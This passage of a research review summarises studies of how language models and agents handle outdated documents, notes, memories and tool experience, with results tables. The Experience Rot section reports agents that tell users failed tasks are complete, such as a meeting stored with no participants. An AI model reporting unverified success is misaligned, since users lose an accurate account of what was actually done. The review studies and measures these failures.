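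Hu and colleagues found no benefit from a similar method. On questions with outdated pages, GPT-5.4 mini scored 62.5% with ranking by relevance and date, and 64.6% when it read everything. The results may conflict because the baselines differed. Ahmed and colleagues compared their method with a system that returned only the most similar passage, so the model might not receive the current version, whereas in Hu and colleagues' test it always did.

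*Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) warns that if a system first keeps only the few passages most similar to the query, it can discard the newest relevant document before taking dates into account.

### Recording when guidance stops applying

A stated validity period addresses the problem more directly than a preference for new documents. It would keep the 2016 rule in use and rule out last year's timetable from the day it expired. In the date test, the two large models also switched almost perfectly when given a validity period, though the small ones remained unreliable.

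Someone still has to record the period during which each document is valid. The 50 items in that test came from reversals for which official sources clearly identified when the old guidance ended, but many real documents have no such source. An end date usually becomes known only when a replacement appears, so whoever maintains the index has to add it to the old entry then. If nobody does, a lapsed recommendation appears to be in force, and a model that applies the validity rule perfectly will still give the old answer.

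## When an agent's own notes and memories are out of date

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act as well as answer. The model writes a command, such as a search or a payment, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context before the next command. The context may also include the traces and replies the model wrote at earlier steps. Many agents also save notes outside the context and retrieve them days or months later.

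An agent can use all of this text as premises for later steps. An agent arranging the trip to Carrow might look up the timetable, note that the train leaves Aldham at 9:24, and read the note a week later when it buys the ticket. If the railway has rescheduled the train in the meantime, the note is stale. A publisher may replace an outdated document, but nobody outside the system will correct the agent's note.

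### An agent that has to keep track of locks

An agent could cope with change by reasoning afresh at every step or by consulting its saved earlier reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory* (October 2026), Mouseli and Moayedi separated the effects of these two approaches. Their agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report. It has to move every unlocked log file from one folder to another, never touch a locked file, and finish with the report locked. It issues one command per turn, for at most eight turns.

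The first message gives the state of every lock. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The agent sees which file changed but has to work out the lock's new state.

| Message | State of beta.log |
|---|---|
| At the start, beta.log is locked | Locked |
| The job flips the lock on beta.log | Unlocked |
| The job flips the lock on gamma.log | Unlocked |
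| The job flips the lock on beta.log | Locked |

Every message and command stays in the context, so no premise is missing. The agent can also use a turn to run a command that reports one file's lock.

Mouseli and Moayedi turned reasoning on or off and varied how much of the agent's earlier writing stayed in the context. "Notes" are the short replies that follow each trace, which often include a reason for the command. The table shows the violation rate, which is the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one.

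| Reasoning at each step | Kept from earlier steps | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands and notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Yes | Commands, notes and traces | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Fresh reasoning prevented most violations even when the software deleted every earlier reasoning trace, and keeping the traces added little. Qwen3-8B completed the task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the reasoning agents were not simply avoiding the task.

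Keeping earlier reasoning in the context helped more in longer episodes. In episodes with 16 turns and seven flips, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 4.6% when only commands stayed in the context and 1.7% when the reasoning traces stayed too. Notes also helped agents that did no new reasoning. Across 400 saved decisions, notes cut violations from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B, partly because the agents attempted fewer moves.

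### When a later event makes a note wrong

For each model, the researchers then chose 150 points at which the agent's latest note about a log file was correct. Half of the notes described the file as unlocked and half as locked. At each point, the agent chose its next command twice, once with no new event and once after a message that the job had just reversed the file's lock status.

When a file became locked after the notes had recorded it as unlocked, Qwen3-8B without fresh reasoning moved the file in 10 of 75 cases with its notes removed and in 31 of 75 with them kept. But when the notes described a file as locked and it still was, keeping them reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3.

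To measure how well actions followed events, Mouseli and Moayedi scored how each new message affected the decision whether to move the file. A case scored 1 if the decision changed in the right direction, −1 if it changed in the wrong direction, and 0 if it didn't change. With notes but no fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.07 and Qwen3.5-9B averaged 0.11. With both notes and fresh reasoning, they averaged 0.33 and 0.31, respectively.

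With fresh reasoning and its notes, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the same lock had changed earlier in the episode, and the trace concluded that the file was unlocked. The model may have mistaken the new announcement for the old one. In a rerun, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 when each announcement was labeled with its position, as in "Event after command 4". These failures therefore seem to come from invalid reasoning steps rather than missing facts, and anyone who compared the trace with the full history could catch them.

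### Actions that follow the wrong history

Earlier tests of whether models rely on their reasoning traces altered the traces but kept the problem the same. Here the researchers tested whether an agent would follow a trace that contradicted its own situation. They built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, had the model reason about each history, and then swapped the traces.

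In 114 pairs where the lock never changed afterwards, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own trace. When given the trace written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 pairs, even though its context began with a message that the file was locked. Changing the history while keeping the trace the same altered the decision in at most two pairs.

The result was similar when the model had to infer the current state from a flip. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs when given the other version's trace, and in 4 when given its own. Qwen3.5-9B followed exchanged traces when the lock had stayed the same, but exchanging them made little difference after a flip.

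Correcting a single line of a trace may not be enough to correct the action. When the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock, the decision to move it changed in just one pair. The rest of the trace still contained the plan. For example, one edited trace listed a file as unlocked and then added "don't touch".

In another test, the researchers replaced the trace with an accurate table of every file's lock status and location. Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 49% to 32% with the table and to 6% with its own trace. With the table, the model checked files less and moved them more, sometimes including files that the table listed as locked. Its own trace apparently helped it both work out the state of the files and connect that state to the right command.

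Both models are small and come from the same developer, Alibaba. The agents always had the full history of events, but many deployed agents delete or summarize old messages to save space and may have only their notes to rely on.

### Remarks that silently cancel earlier ones

The file system sends a notification for every change, but people seldom tell an assistant which of their earlier remarks no longer apply. *STALE*, a benchmark that Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) published in May, tests whether models can work this out. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. The assistant should then change its advice about getting to work, even though the second remark doesn't mention cycling.

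Language models wrote the benchmark's 400 such scenarios, and researchers reviewed them. Each scenario places the two remarks in a history of 50 conversations totaling about 150,000 tokens. In half the scenarios, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who has given Seattle as home later talks about getting the utilities connected in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as with the broken leg.

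Each scenario comes with three questions. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine models tested, handled each kind correctly.

| Kind of question | Example | Both remarks about the same thing | Change with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old state | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Presupposes the old state | Since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan? | 30% | 14% |
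| Makes a practical request | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

The average of the six figures is 55.2%. Qwen3.5-27B came second with 31.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

The fall from 92% to 30% shows that a model can recognize an outdated fact when asked about it and still accept the same fact as the premise of a request. Some of these failures are disputable. A person with a broken leg may still want to maintain a bike, and a statement that the user cycles every day could mean that the leg has healed. But a model could pass just by acknowledging the new situation, for example by adding a remark about the injury to a maintenance plan.

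Some of the inferences are also uncertain. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence of a move, but the user might be on vacation. For the direct question, the grading instructions accept an answer that the old information may be out of date, which is all the clue supports.

### Why finding the new fact is not enough

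A natural remedy is to store facts from each conversation and retrieve the relevant ones. Chao and colleagues tested five such memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Only LightMem clearly beat the same model reading the history directly, scoring 17.8% compared with 8.7%.

The new fact was among the 20 notes LightMem retrieved for 77.5% of the direct and presupposing questions. Even when it was there, the system failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the presupposing ones. The old note ranked first for most of these questions, probably because it more closely resembled the question.

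The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. It looked up the three most similar notes, and in 60.5% of cases they included the one that the remark had made obsolete. It classified only 3.3% of those obsolete notes as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

Models can choose an outdated fact even when they are told which facts are newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements at a time and told them that higher numbers were newer and replaced older claims. They asked 74 questions, first with the newest fact and three unrelated statements, then with the outdated fact replacing one of the unrelated statements.

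| Model | Correct, without the outdated fact | Correct, with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 100% | 87.8% |

In all 50 errors, the models gave the outdated value even though the newest fact was in the context. This October 2026 study tested only small models, and its facts were artificial in a way that may exaggerate the effect. For example, one newer statement named Thomas Kyd as having written *The Marriage of Figaro*, instead of Pierre Beaumarchais, who really wrote it. Training may therefore have biased the models toward many of the "outdated" answers.

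*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) found a similar gap with agents that carry out tasks, such as paying a refund whose agreed amount has changed since an earlier session. When retrieval supplied the updated value, GPT-4.1 mini acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the automatic check missed some values the agent wrote in another format.

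### Deciding what is valid when a memory is written

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that settles such conflicts before anyone asks a question. When a new conversation arrives, a language model extracts any changes in the user's situation. The system then searches for older notes that these changes could affect, including notes on related subjects. An injury, for example, leads it to check notes about commuting. The model labels each older note as still valid, stale, replaced or unresolved. Later answers can rely only on active notes. Stale notes serve as history, and an unresolved note prevents the system from falling back on the old assumption.

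With this design, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Most of the advantage over Gemini came from questions that presuppose the old state, where CUPMem scored 75–78% and GPT-4o-mini alone scored zero. On practical requests, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini. Even with the outdated premise blocked, GPT-4o-mini still had to work out what to recommend instead, and it may have failed to use the new fact in its plan.

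CUPMem also depends on a list of subjects that its designers fixed in advance. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Each scenario contains a single change, and the questions come while that change still matters, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system would restore the cycling note once the leg had healed.

Mishra and Mishra's results also favor resolving conflicts when a note is written. When a fact had changed, agents whose memory overwrote old values succeeded on 70–100% of the tasks that depended on it. Agents that retrieved notes by similarity succeeded on 30–95%, depending on the model. Adding retrieval to an overwriting memory made GPT-4.1 mini worse because it brought back the old values.

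The same model succeeded in 95–100% of these tasks when it could read full transcripts of the earlier sessions, whereas GPT-4o-mini did very badly in STALE even though both remarks were in its context. The models and tasks differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that users in the refund tasks stated the new value directly, while STALE requires the model to infer that something has changed.

### Experience with a tool that has changed

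An agent's memory of how it used a tool can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when a tool changes after an agent has used it successfully. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting by entering the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". For the next meeting, the agent receives a tool description that lists "guests", but it writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field, and stores a meeting with no participants. The agent then tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

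Six models performed such tasks with no earlier experience, with experience of the current version, or with experience of a version that had since changed. The documentation was complete in some tests, but in others it left out what a value meant, for instance by giving priorities from 1 to 4 without saying which was highest.

| Documentation | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
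|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Experience made agents much less likely to check the documentation. When only the documentation gave the field names, every agent without experience searched it before making a change. With experience, at most 6% of runs included a search, whether or not the experience was current. In one trace, a model noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool's description and used it anyway, reasoning: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." The first sentence was true, but the conclusion followed only if the tool had not changed.

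Agents with outdated experience did worse the more earlier tasks they had done, succeeding 46% of the time after one task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. With complete documentation, agents ended 347 of 348 failed runs by reporting that the task was done, so a user would have had little reason to look for the error.

Warning the agent that the service had been updated raised its success rate only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation, placed next to the request, raised it to 99% when the documentation was complete but had almost no effect when it was incomplete. The most reliable remedy was to have the agent read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch. This raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took two to three times as many runs of the model's loop as a task where the agent's experience was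 current.

Agents sometimes checked their results because their history included a check. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the result, success with outdated experience was 88% because the agents copied that step. Tests that use such histories could therefore make agents look safer than they are. None of the six models was among the leading models of late 2026.

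### Checking a memory's premises before using it

If the action is a payment, an agent that reads back the result may discover a mistake too late. Suppose an agent looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching account, pays the friend, and saves the account in a note. If the number later passes to someone else, the agent may use the note and pay a stranger. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, November 2026) tests agents on tasks like this, in which databases change between sessions without notice.

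Their remedy stores each note with the premises behind it. For the payment, these are the phone number, the contact it belongs to and that contact's account. Before the agent reuses the note, software looks up each premise again. The agent can use the note if every premise still matches, and otherwise it starts over. The table compares success on 700 tasks for a model with 27 billion parameters.

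| Memory | Databases unchanged | Databases changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Retrieved notes | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Notes with premises checked | 80.7% | 70.6% |

In a separate count of 849 attempts at tasks that required an action, agents with ordinary notes acted on the wrong target 143 times after the change. Agents with no memory and agents that checked premises each did so once. The agents that checked premises were barely more accurate than those with no memory, but each success cost about a quarter less because they could still reuse valid notes.

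The researchers wrote most of these checks by hand for particular kinds of task. A version in which the model wrote its own checks succeeded 69.3% of the time after a change. A check can also be too narrow. For example, a check that a song is still the most played in a library might cover only the three songs that used to lead the list, and so miss another that had overtaken them. Ren and Zhang repeated the main findings on a second open model, with 35 billion parameters, but not on any leading commercial model.

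### Decisions that news overtakes

A decision can be based on current facts and still be wrong by the time someone carries it out. In *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (October 2026), Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat give the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the power company announces emergency work at a substation, starting at 19:50. The notice doesn't name the restaurant, but the substation supplies its district.

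If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the chance that it still holds when the user acts is

e^(−λ(f + g)),

where f is the time between the last check and the decision, and g is the time between the decision and the action. Checking immediately before the decision makes f zero, but the chance still can't exceed e^(−λg). For a fact that changes once every 30 days on average and a plan that is three days off, the limit is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Only news that arrives after the decision can improve on this.

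The researchers therefore had a model write "watch conditions" when it made a decision. These conditions describe events that would spoil the plan and name everything the plan depends on, including the substation. Software compares each new notice with the conditions and passes likely matches to the model, which reconsiders its decision just before it is too late to change it. In a test of 128 invented decisions, half of which needed to change, matching notices to the conditions gave higher accuracy than matching them to the text of the decision alone.

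| Model | No later news | Notices matched to the decision | Notices matched to watch conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 78.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.0% | 60.2% | 64.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 50.0% | 55.5% | 61.7% |

Claude, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B all changed the plan at least 90% of the time when they received a notice that should have changed it. The two weaker models, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B, also abandoned plans that were still good. In 16 cases where the disruption would end before the activity began, Claude kept its choice every time and the other two never did. They reacted to the news of a disruption without working out whether it would still be going on at dinnertime. Size alone doesn't explain these errors, since Qwen3-235B is far larger than most of the models in the memory studies.
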